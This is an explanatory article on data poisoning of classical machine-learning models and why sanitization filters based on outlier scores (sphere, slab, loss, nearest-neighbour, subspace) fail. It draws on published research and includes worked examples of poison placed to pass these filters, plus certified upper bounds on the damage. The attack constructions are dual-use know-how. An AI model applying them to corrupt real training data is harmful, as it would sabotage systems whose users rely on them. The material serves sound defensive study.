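# Data poisons that look like normal training data, and why outlier filters miss them

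## What do outlier filters remove from training data, and what do they assume?

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because many machine learning systems learn from data that strangers supply, such as emails, product reviews, web images and network traffic. They don't need access to the model or the computers that train it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that opening a user account can be enough.

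In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues gave one of the early demonstrations by attacking SpamBayes, a free spam filter that learns from its users' mail. Their attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. After SpamBayes had trained on these emails as spam, it counted everyday words as evidence of spam. An attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

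A common defence is a sanitization filter, which scores each training point by how unusual it is and deletes the highest-scoring points before training. The filter has to be automatic, particularly in deep learning, where data sets are so large and varied that checking every example is impractical, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

### Training behind a filter

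The most precise results about such filters concern a simple model, the linear classifier with two classes. Each training point is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts, and $y$ is a label, $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so a flat boundary separates the points it labels $+1$ from those it labels $-1$. Training means choosing the weights that minimize a measure of error called the loss.

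The support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier that most of this work uses, relies on the hinge loss:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$$

The product $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive when the prediction is right. A point's loss is zero when this product is 1 or more. Below 1, the loss rises linearly, reaching 1 on the boundary and increasing without limit on the wrong side. The SVM minimises the average loss plus a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$, that keeps the weights small.

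If nothing limits the loss from a single training point, a badly placed point can change the model a lot. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov gave one image of a handwritten digit the wrong label, then adjusted its pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the hinge loss on held-out images. They recomputed the SVM after every step. The training set held 100 images, and no filter was applied to it. With the mislabelled image unadjusted, the error rate was 2–5%; after the adjustments, it was 15–20%.

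In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) model poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender who filters the data. The attacker adds a set $D_p$ of $\varepsilon n$ points to a clean data set $D_c$ of $n$ points, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison fraction (at most 3% in their experiments). The defender sees only the mixture, $D = D_c \cup D_p$, and proceeds as follows.

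1. Estimate the filter's parameters $\beta$, such as the average point of each class, from $D$.
2. Give every point a score $s_\beta(x, y)$ and keep those below a threshold $\tau_y$ for their class. All the points, with their labels, that would survive this test form the feasible set, $F = \{(x,y) : s_\beta(x,y) < \tau_y\}$.
3. Train on the survivors:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{|D \cap F|}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D \cap F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

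The threshold is usually a quantile. Koh and colleagues delete the worst 5% of each class, while Steinhardt and colleagues give 30% as an example. A quantile rule deletes its quota whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the defender always loses some clean points. If an attacker splits 3% poison evenly between two classes of equal size, a 5% cut is large enough to remove every poisoned point, but only if the score ranks them all among the worst 5% of their class.

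### Five scores for unusualness

Five scores recur in this literature. Here, $\mu_y$ is the centroid (the average point) of class $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ is the centroid of the other class.

- The sphere filter uses $\|x - \mu_y\|_2$, the straight-line distance from a point to the centroid of the class named on its label. Some papers call it the L2 defense.
- The slab filter uses $|(x - \mu_y)^\top(\mu_y - \mu_{-y})|$. It counts displacement only along the line that joins the two centroids and ignores every other direction.
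- The loss filter uses $\ell(\beta; x, y)$, where $\beta$ is the set of weights that a model learns from all the data, poison included. It deletes the points that this model fits badly.
- The nearest-neighbour filter uses the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the data, with $k = 5$ in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. It deletes isolated points.
- The subspace filter, or SVD filter, uses $\|(I - \beta\beta^\top)x\|_2$. Here the columns of $\beta$ are the few directions that account for most of the data, which a standard matrix method called singular value decomposition finds. The score is the size of whatever part of $x$ those directions leave over.

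These scores can give opposite results for the same point. Suppose the positive class has its centroid at $(2, 0)$ and the negative class at $(-2, 0)$. A point at $(2, 5)$ with a positive label lies 5 units from its centroid but has a slab score of 0, since it is displaced at right angles to the line between the centroids. A point at $(-1, 0)$ with a positive label lies only 3 units from its centroid but has a slab score of 12, and it is just 1 unit from the negative centroid. A sphere filter with radius 4 deletes the harmless-looking first point and keeps the obviously mislabelled second one. A slab filter with its threshold at 8 does the reverse. The loss filter would probably give the same result as the slab filter here. For a linear model the two are similar, except that the loss filter learns its direction from the data, whereas the slab filter always uses the line between the centroids.

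The defender also has to obtain $\beta$. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish an oracle filter, which uses the true class centroids, from a refitted filter, which estimates them from data that already includes the poison. Nobody can build the oracle in practice, but it is a useful limiting case, because if an attack gets past even the oracle, a defender with estimated centroids has reason to worry. An attacker can also try to shift a refitted filter itself, and how easy this is depends on the score. A small dose of poison hardly shifts a centroid if the clean data cluster well, because the centroid averages over a whole class. A nearest-neighbour distance is easier to shift because it depends on only a handful of points.

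Network security provided an early case of an attacker shifting what a detector treats as normal. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that, like the subspace filter, learns the main patterns of variation in its data, here the traffic of a backbone network, and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe the attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview by members of the same team. The attacker first sends junk traffic along the route of a planned flood. This makes traffic on that route more variable, so the learned patterns shift towards it and the later flood no longer stands out. When the junk raised average traffic on the links by 10%, the share of floods that escaped detection rose from 3.67% to 28%. A slower version, with a little more junk every week, also worked. The detector dropped everything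 it had flagged in the previous week's data before retraining, but it still learned from the junk it had missed.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error rate on ordinary test data. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless to everyone. A targeted attack aims to change the predictions on one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Huang and colleagues treat these as two ends of a spectrum.

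The spam experiments had already shown how much this difference matters to a defender. Besides the dictionary-word attack, Nelson and colleagues tried a "focused attack". In their example, a dishonest contractor wants a rival's bid to land in the victim's spam folder, so he sends the victim spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target changed its classification in 60% of cases.

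Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence tested against both attacks, measures harm directly instead of unusualness. It trains a small spam filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect email, and counts the mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this over five random draws and discards the email if the average damage is too large. In small preliminary tests, RONI caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. RONI failed on the focused emails because their damage falls on one message that has not arrived yet, so the messages the defender already holds may show no damage. This problem is unrelated to the small scale of the tests.

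Attackers also differ in their control over labels. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker choose the label of each added point, which they list as a practical limitation because trusted people do the labelling in many systems. Later work on images addresses this limitation with clean-label poison, in which the attacker slightly alters a training image but keeps its original label, which a human inspector would still call correct.

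Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a great deal. The attacker in Koh and colleagues knows the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and even the test set, but cannot edit or delete existing data, since that would require breaking into the system. This assumption follows a rule of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. It also has a practical basis. Steinhardt and colleagues note that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details, and Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker without the real training set could use a substitute drawn from the same source. Huang and colleagues warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic. That seems a fair warning about any particular spammer, but the worst case is the right one to study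 when asking what a filter can guarantee.

### Three meanings of "typical"

Outlier filtering depends on an argument that Koh and colleagues state from the attacker's side. Poison that looks like clean data should have little effect on the learned model, so an attacker who wants a larger effect must use poison that looks different, and the filter will find it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between strength and stealth, in which smaller alterations get past the filter but also change the model less.

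Some evidence supports the assumption that poisoned data looks unusual. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested could evade their five filters. But most of those attacks were designed without filters in mind, and Koh and colleagues later built attacks that evade all five.

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008), the paper that gave sanitization its name, describes a way to clean the traffic records from which intrusion detectors learn what is normal. The researchers cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices, trained a small model on each slice, and had the models vote on every packet. The method assumes that any given attack is rare and short-lived, so that only a few of the models have learned to accept it. It did very well on ordinary attacks. One detector, Anagram, went from catching none of the attacks on three servers to catching all of them.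 But when the researchers planted the same attack packet in every slice, detection fell to between 29% and 38%. The paper explains that "attack vectors that saturate training data define normal traffic patterns". Because the vote measures how common a packet is, a patient attacker can undermine it by repeating the attack throughout the training period.

One problem is that a point can be judged typical using a statistic, human inspection, or the trained model, and it may pass one of these tests but fail another.

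A statistical filter and a human reader can disagree about which data look abnormal. A text filter may check only word counts, so a poisoned point can have ordinary counts but correspond to no grammatical sentence, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge of their own framework. A reader would reject such a point at once. Any reader would agree that the dictionary emails are spam, so their label is correct, but a crude length check would expose them, because at 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original data set. Innocent data can also fail a statistical test. Cretu and colleagues mention the random strings in web cookies, which are irregular but not an attack.

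A third kind of filter treats a point as typical if its loss under the trained model is low. This is the least reliable of the three tests, because the model may have learned from the poison. A person can see immediately that an image of a 7 is mislabeled as a 1, but an SVM trained on enough such images can shift its boundary until they fit and have little or no loss. Koh and colleagues found that poisoned points need not have high loss under the poisoned model, so discarding the points it fits badly may not remove them. High loss is also weak evidence of poisoning. On the IMDB collection of film reviews, an SVM trained only on clean data still misclassifies about 12% of the test reviews, none of which are poisoned.

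## Why can points at an ordinary distance from their class centre still move a model?

Poison that lies close enough to its class centre to look normal can still do much harm when the data have thousands of features. The case for outlier filters rests on the assumption that it can't, which is reasonable in two dimensions. If a class is a round cloud with a spread of 1 in every direction, half of its points lie within about 1.2 units of the centre, and if poison at that distance makes up 3% of the class, it shifts the class average by only about 0.03 units.

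### A worked example

Suppose the data has $d$ features and two classes. Each class is a spherical Gaussian, meaning that every feature varies independently around its class average in a bell curve with variance 1. The positive class has its centroid at $e_1$, the point with 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in all others, and the negative class at $-e_1$. Only the first feature carries information about the label.

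The defender has unlimited clean data and uses a linear classifier whose weights are the difference between the two class averages, $\theta = \hat\mu_+ - \hat\mu_-$. On clean data $\theta = 2e_1$, so the classifier checks only the sign of the first feature. For a positive point, that feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and it falls below zero 15.9% of the time. The negative class mirrors this, so the clean error rate is 15.9%.

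Clean points lie far from their centroid. Each feature adds 1 on average to the squared distance, so with $d$ features the typical distance is about $\sqrt{d}$. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) attributes this growth to the way distance adds up the deviations in all dimensions without dividing by the number of dimensions. The distances also vary very little. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025), on robust estimation of averages, bounds the probability that the squared distance differs from $d$ by more than $t\sqrt{d}$, and this bound shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. With 10,000 features, more than 99% of clean points lie between 98 and 102 units from their centroid.

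The attacker now picks a direction $v$ at right angles to $e_1$ and adds 3% poison to each class, exactly 100 from its centre. The positive poison goes at $e_1 + 100v$ and the negative poison at $-e_1 - 100v$.

1. The positive average becomes $\hat\mu_+ = e_1 + \frac{0.03 \cdot 100}{1.03}\,v \approx e_1 + 2.91v$. The negative average moves by the same amount the other way.
2. The weights become $\theta \approx 2e_1 + 5.83v$, which point mostly along a direction that has nothing to do with the label.
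3. For a clean positive test point, $\theta^\top x$ still has an average of 2, but its standard deviation has grown from 2 to $\sqrt{2^2 + 5.83^2} \approx 6.16$.
4. The classifier errs when $\theta^\top x$ falls below zero, only $2/6.16 \approx 0.32$ standard deviations under the average. That happens about 37% of the time.

For any $d$ and $\varepsilon$, write $m$ for the distance that each class average moves and $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Then

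$$m = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{error} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}\right)$$

With the poison fraction held at 3%, the recipe gives these results:

| Features | Distance of poison from centroid | Shift of each class average | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.29 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.92 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.91 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 29.1 | 49% |

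The shift grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an attacker who poisons a tenth as large a fraction of the data can do the same damage in a hundred times as many dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, put the ordinary sampling error of an average at about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which vanishes as the number of points $n$ grows. The shift from poison depends on the fraction of bad points, so collecting more data doesn't reduce it if the attacker poisons the same fraction.

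Clean and poisoned points are both 100 units from the class centre, but they differ in direction. A clean point's displacement is spread at random over all 10,000 features, so only about 1 unit of it lies along $v$, and these small shifts cancel across the class. The poisoned points are all displaced the full 100 units in the same direction along $v$, so their displacements add up.

### How each filter scores the poison

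An oracle sphere filter gives the poison a score of 100, which is the median score of the clean points. Tightening the radius does not solve the problem. A radius of 98 would delete about 99.8% of the clean data, yet poison at a distance of 97.9 would pass and still shift the average by 2.85, measured against the full clean set. Refitting the filter makes the poison slightly harder to detect, because the estimated centroid has moved towards the poison, which now lies 97.1 units from it, closer than practically every clean point.

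The oracle slab filter does no better. The poison has no displacement along the line between the true centroids, so it scores 0, while the average clean point scores 1.6.

The refitted slab filter does catch this poison. The line between the estimated centroids has tilted towards $v$, so the poisoned points score about 566 and clean points typically about 17. Deleting the worst 5% of each class removes all the poison, and the error rate returns to almost exactly 15.9%. The realistic filter beats the oracle because it measures along the direction the poison has tilted, while the oracle slab measures only along the direction that separates the clean classes.

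That success depends on the attacker ignoring the refitted slab. Suppose instead the attacker moves the positive poison 22 units from $e_1$ towards the negative side and 16.5 units along $v$, and mirrors this for the negative class. The estimated centroids are then near $\pm(0.36, 0.48)$ in these two directions. The poison is displaced at right angles to the line joining them, so its refitted slab score is roughly 0. It also lies well inside the sphere. The error rate is about 27%. The hypothetical oracle slab would easily catch this version, with a score of 44.

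Checking features one at a time doesn't catch these points either, because the attacker spreads $v$ over all the features that don't matter. Each poisoned point then moves by an unremarkable 1 unit in each of them, whereas putting all of $v$ in a single feature would produce a value 100 standard deviations from its average. A defender might also replace each class average with the median of every feature. The median resists outliers very well in one dimension, but Diakonikolas and Kane note that this estimate can still be off by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. In the worked example it does worse than the average. Each feature's median moves by 0.038, which over 10,000 features gives a total shift of 3.76 and an error rate of about 40%.

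### Would a perfect model of the clean data help?

Distance from a centroid is a crude measure, but Koh and colleagues doubt that a better one would solve the problem. A defender could train a generative model to learn the distribution of the clean data, then delete points with low probability under the model. Citing Steinhardt's doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), Koh and colleagues argue that for many natural distributions, including Gaussians, even a perfect generative model would not stop an attacker from badly skewing the averages.

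The spherical Gaussian makes the point plainly, since the logarithm of its density is

$$\log p(x \mid y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \mu_y\|_2^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi)$$

Only the distance from the centroid varies from point to point in this formula. Deleting points of low density is therefore the same as applying a sphere filter, and the poison at distance 100 has the density of a median clean point. Knowing the true distribution wouldn't make the poisoned labels look wrong either. In the original example, a point with the features of a positive poisoned point has an 88% probability of being labelled positive under that distribution.

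Poison can also pass tests that don't rely on density. Suppose the attacker draws one random displacement $z$ from the clean distribution and places all the positive poison at $e_1 + z$ and all the negative poison at $-e_1 - z$. Both locations are then draws from their classes. Any fixed test that examines one point at a time and passes 95% of each clean class will pass both locations at least 90% of the time, and an attacker who knows the test can redraw until they pass. Removing duplicates does little to stop this, because a little noise makes the copies distinct. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019), which uses the same construction to test an estimator, notes that contamination with a small spread behaves the same way as contamination at a single point.

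Koh and colleagues add a more speculative reason for doubt, which applies to the imperfect models that people can build. Attackers can already find adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier mislabels them. Similar searches could probably find harmful points that a generative model accepts. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

The argument about perfect models applies only to tests that examine one point at a time. Multiplying the densities of all the points together wouldn't reveal this poison either, because the product depends on the same distances. But a defender can find it easily by comparing the points with one another, because the poison raises the variance within each class along $v$ from the expected 1 to about 284.

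### Why the evidence lies in the group

Poison that shifts the average a long way must also greatly increase the variance in some direction. In Diakonikolas and Kane's argument, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of bad points moves the average by $\delta$ in some direction, those points must lie, on average, at least $\delta/\varepsilon$ away in that direction. They then add at least $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance. Poison scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean data, but its displacements cancel and do little damage. The defender therefore needs to find only outliers that shift the average in the same direction, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy". Robust estimators look for them in the directions of unusually high variance.

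Poisoned points can share a direction without forming a tight cluster. Suppose each poisoned point moves only 10 units along $v$ and otherwise varies like a clean point. Its distance from the centroid is about 100.5, which is ordinary. The defender learns almost nothing by comparing two poisoned points, because many pairs of clean points align just as closely by chance. Yet the variance along $v$ almost quadruples. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) notes that slight biases in a shared direction are hard to detect from a few samples at a time, and that detecting them may require information about the geometry of the whole data set. This weaker version does little damage, though, with an error rate of about 17%.

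*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) expresses the same idea without using variance. If the clean data have a diameter of $\rho$, discarding points far from most of the others leaves an error of up to order $\varepsilon\rho$, and $\rho$ usually grows with the dimension. The paper instead proposes a condition called resilience, which requires that removing any small fraction of the data barely changes the average. The clean Gaussian classes meet this condition well, since removing the most damaging 3% of a class shifts its average by only about 0.07. Removing the poison from the original example shifts the average by 2.91.

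### How far the example carries

The $d$ in $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ is better read as the number of independent directions in which the data vary than as the number of columns in the data set. If 10,000 pixel values vary in only 100 independent directions, a typical point lies about 10 units from its centroid, and a perfect model would reject anything that strayed outside those directions. The error in the example would then be 17%, not 37%. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, argue that high intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread, gives attackers room to move a model. Their theorem concerns how much data a density-based filter needs, so it supports this reading of $d$ without proving it. Steinhardt and colleagues, in their work on certified defenses, also argue that irrelevant features give attackers this room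 in the IMDB film reviews. The worked example is an extreme case, since 9,999 of its 10,000 features are irrelevant.

The effect of a poison also depends on the classifier. A difference-of-averages classifier responds to every point in proportion to its displacement, however well it already fits that point. In an SVM, a point's hinge loss has no gradient once $y\,\theta^\top x$ exceeds 1. The poison at $e_1 + 100v$ is already on the correct side of the clean boundary, and even if its product were below 1, a weight of just 0.01 along $v$ would add 1 to it. This poison would therefore hardly move an SVM. Koh and colleagues say only that the $\sqrt{d}$ result "aligns with" their experiments on linear classifiers. To damage an SVM, an attacker has to find points inside the feasible set that the model can fit only by getting clean points wrong.

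## How much damage can poison do inside a sphere and slab filter?

Testing a filter against known attacks can't show the most damage that poison could do, because someone may find a better attack later. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculate an approximate upper limit, or certificate, on the loss that any attack could cause on a given data set. The same calculation produces an attack, which shows how close an attacker can get to the limit. To get through their filter, a point has to pass both the sphere and the slab. In the basic version, this is an oracle filter, which the poison cannot shift.

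### Turning the worst case into a game

The aim is to find an upper bound on the test loss of the defender's model when the attacker chooses the most harmful $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points. This worst-case loss is hard to calculate directly because the attacker tries to raise the loss on test data, while the defender minimises the loss on training data. Steinhardt and colleagues use three steps to reformulate the problem so that both sides optimise the same quantity.

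1. They replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data, $L_c(\theta)$.
2. They add the loss on the poison that passes the filter. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. They assume that the defender trains on all the clean data, including clean points that the filter would delete.

The result is the minimax loss:

$$\mathbf{M} = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\;\min_{\|\theta\|_2 \le \rho}\;\Big[L_c(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta; x, y)\Big]$$

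The cap $\rho$ on the length of the weights does the job of the SVM's penalty on large weights.

Replacing test loss with training loss fails if the model overfits. A standard theorem limits the gap between the two, but only loosely. With 13,007 training points, the size of one of the paper's data sets, it allows a gap of about $0.028\,\rho R$ at 95% confidence, where $R$ is the length of the longest data point. The model can fit a point with zero loss only if $\rho R$ is at least 1. If $\rho R$ were 10, the allowed gap would be 0.28, well above the losses the paper later certifies. In practice, measured test errors seem to justify the replacement more than the theorem does.

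Adding the poison's loss always gives a valid upper limit, but the limit is loose if the trained model doesn't fit the poison, because much of $\mathbf{M}$ is then loss on the poison itself, which does no harm. Koh and colleagues explain that this can happen when $\varepsilon$ is small, because training loss is lower when the model misfits a few impossible points than when it misfits many clean ones. Their improved attack picks poison that the damaged model can fit.

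The assumption about clean data fails if the filter removes clean points that shape the decision boundary. This is a reasonable concern here because Steinhardt and colleagues plot thresholds set at the 70th percentile of the clean data.

### The worst point for a given model

In $\mathbf{M}$, the defender chooses weights after seeing the poison. Reversing the order can only help the attacker, who now gets to respond to fixed weights, so it gives an upper limit on $\mathbf{M}$:

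$$\mathbf{M} \le \min_{\|\theta\|_2 \le \rho} U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Once $\theta$ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss to the total, independently of the others. The attacker can therefore maximize the total by finding the single point with the highest loss and placing all $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points there, instead of searching over whole sets of poison.

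For the sphere filter alone, this point has a simple formula. The hinge loss rises as $y\,\theta^\top x$ falls. Write $x = \mu_y + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a displacement no longer than the radius $r$. Then $y\,\theta^\top x = y\,\theta^\top\mu_y + y\,\theta^\top\delta$, and the last term is smallest when $\delta$ uses the whole radius and points directly against $y\theta$:

$$x = \mu_y - y\,r\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}, \qquad \ell = \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top\mu_y + r\|\theta\|_2\big)$$

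The attacker calculates this for both labels and keeps whichever gives the higher loss.

Adding the slab turns the search into a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves:

$$\min_x \; y\,\theta^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-\mu_y\|_2^2 \le r^2, \quad |(x-\mu_y)^\top(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})| \le s$$

If the slab rules out the sphere's worst point, the attacker goes as far along the line between the centroids as the slab allows and spends the rest of the radius sideways. Let $w = s/\|\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\|_2$ be the greatest distance allowed along that line. Split the weights into a part along the line, $\theta_\parallel$, and a sideways part, $\theta_\perp$. The worst loss is then

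$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top\mu_y + w\,\|\theta_\parallel\|_2 + \sqrt{r^2-w^2}\,\|\theta_\perp\|_2\big)$$

To see what the slab contributes, suppose the defender trains an SVM on the earlier Gaussian data, which has 10,000 features, clean points about 100 units from their centroid and 3% poison. With a sphere of radius 100 and no slab, each unit of weight adds about 100 to the worst loss, and so about 3 to $U$, but can lower the clean loss by at most 1. $U$ is therefore smallest when all the weights are zero, which gives $U = 1.03$, no better than for a model that has learned nothing.

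A slab that keeps 95% of the clean points has $w = 1.96$. Weight along the line between the centroids now raises $U$ much less. A model with all its weight along that line, and none on the other 9,999 features, has a $U$ of about 0.45, against a minimum clean loss of 0.38. No poison that passes both filters can therefore push the SVM's clean loss above about 0.45. The same oracle slab did not protect the difference-of-averages classifier, because sideways displacement always affects that classifier.

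### Building the limit and the attack together

With the hinge loss, $U$ is convex in $\theta$ whatever the shape of the feasible set, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero, where every point has a hinge loss of 1 and $U = 1 + \varepsilon$. It then repeats these steps $\varepsilon n$ times:

1. Find the point in $F$ with the highest loss under the current weights, and add it to the attack.
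2. Calculate $U$ for the current weights, and record the lowest value so far as $U^*$.
3. Take the gradient of the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the gradient of the new point's loss, and subtract it from a running total $z$.
4. Set the new weights to $z/\lambda$. The divisor $\lambda$ starts at $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and grows when necessary to keep the length of the weights within $\rho$.

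At the end, $U^*$ is the upper limit and the collected points are the attack. Training on the clean data plus these points gives a total loss that cannot exceed $\mathbf{M}$, because this is only one of the attacks that $\mathbf{M}$ covers. The true value of $\mathbf{M}$ therefore lies between the attack's loss and $U^*$. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap is small:

$$U^* - \min_{\|\theta\|_2 \le \rho}\Big[L_c(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}$$

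Regret is the algorithm's total loss over its steps, minus the total loss of the best single set of weights chosen with hindsight. At each step, the algorithm's loss is exactly $U$ at its current weights, because it has just added the worst point for them. Its average loss is therefore at least $U^*$. The best weights in hindsight are fitted to all the collected points at once, so their average loss is the training loss under the attack. The gap between the limit and that training loss can't exceed the difference between the two averages, which is the average regret. With a suitable step size, average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$, so the gap closes as the number of poisoned points grows.

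### Images and text behind an oracle filter

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested two image tasks. In MNIST-1-7, a model learns to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using 13,007 training images of 784 pixels each. In Dogfish, a model learns to tell dogs from fish using 1,800 training images, each represented by 2,048 features from an existing neural network.

Poison did little damage on either MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish. Even with 30% poison, $U^*$ stayed at or below about 0.1. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss also caps the error rate, which gives certified limits of 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks tested pushed the test error above 4%. The paper's own attack nearly reached the limit on training loss, as the theory predicts. Except at small $\varepsilon$, the SVM fitted the poison almost perfectly, apparently because it could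 do so without misclassifying much clean data.

Two simpler attacks did less damage. One adjusts poisoned points by gradient steps, as Biggio and colleagues did, and the other copies clean points with the opposite label. The gradient attack seemed to get stuck in local optima, and the label-flipping attack was too weak. On MNIST-1-7, most of the stronger attack's poisoned points were close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set.

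In text data, word counts must be whole numbers. This requirement turns the quadratic program into an integer program, which can be very slow to solve. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped the requirement when computing the upper limit. This enlarges the feasible set, so the limit stays valid but becomes looser.

The attack still needs whole-number word counts. For the Enron spam data, with 4,137 emails and 5,166 distinct words, a solver found approximate whole-number solutions. The IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 documents and 89,527 words, were too large for this approach, so the researchers rounded fractional solutions at random. For example, 0.3 became 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

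Random rounding tends to push points away from the centroid. A value of 0.01 has a 1% chance of being rounded to 1, so its expected square rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Over thousands of words, this adds up to a much greater distance. According to Koh and colleagues, the original attack allowed for this by searching within a smaller radius, which made it weaker.

On both text data sets, the attack did far less damage than the upper limit. Even so, 3% poison raised the test error on IMDB from 12% to 23%. The filter already used the true centroids, so estimating them better would not have helped.

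### What the limit depends on

The calculation starts from clean training data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a design tool. A developer can run it on data sets known to be clean, see how well a filter limits damage, and gain some confidence before using the filter on other data. The calculation does not certify the model the developer deploys.

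It also limits only the average loss. A certified error rate of 7% doesn't specify which inputs are misclassified, so a targeted attack that changes the classification of one chosen email could succeed while the average loss stays well below the limit.

The argument also needs a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. An attacker might steer a network's training into a bad local minimum where the loss exceeds the bound $U^*$. Later researchers have certified networks by other methods, such as tracking the range of values each weight could take during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) is one example, and it assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, the starting weights, the data and the training settings.

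Many of these certificates are incomplete: they can fail to certify a model that is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) traces this to the approximations in earlier methods. It presents a sound and complete framework for standard training procedures, so its certificate holds exactly when no permitted attack can succeed.

### When the poison moves the filter

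If the defender refits the filter on the poisoned data, the feasible set depends on the attack, so the poison only has to pass a filter it has helped to shape.

For the sphere, refitting to the poisoned data makes little difference unless the attacker controls a lot of data. Suppose the classes are equal in size and the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data, all to one class. That class then has 0.6 poisoned points for every clean one. If the sphere stays centred on the true centroid, poison at its edge shifts the class average by $0.6r/1.6 = 0.375r$. If the defender refits the sphere, its centre moves toward the poison, which can then be $1.6r$ from the true centroid and shift the average by $0.6r$. With 3% poison, the two shifts are $0.057r$ and $0.060r$.

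The slab is more fragile because it depends on the direction of the line between the centroids. In high dimensions that line can be much shorter than the sphere's radius, so even a modest shift of one centroid can rotate it through a large angle. Steinhardt and colleagues show this on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison. Nearly all the poison sits in one place and pulls its class centroid toward it. This rotates the slab, which then lets through poison far beyond the other class's centroid, well outside the original feasible set.

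Finding the best attack of this kind is harder, since a single worst point may no longer be enough. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four distinct points are enough. Suppose two poisoned points have the same label and both have positive hinge loss. Replacing them with two copies of their average leaves the class centroid and the total loss unchanged, and the copies still pass the filter. Points with zero loss, which can still help the attacker by moving a centroid, can be merged in the same way. This leaves at most one distinct point of each kind in each of the two classes, or four in total.

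The filter's constraints and the loss depend only on the inner products between seven vectors: the four poisoned points, the two clean centroids and the model's weights. Once the share of poison at each of the four points is fixed, a semidefinite program finds the most harmful $7 \times 7$ table of inner products, and the researchers reconstruct the points from it. They repeat this for many random choices of shares and keep the most harmful result.

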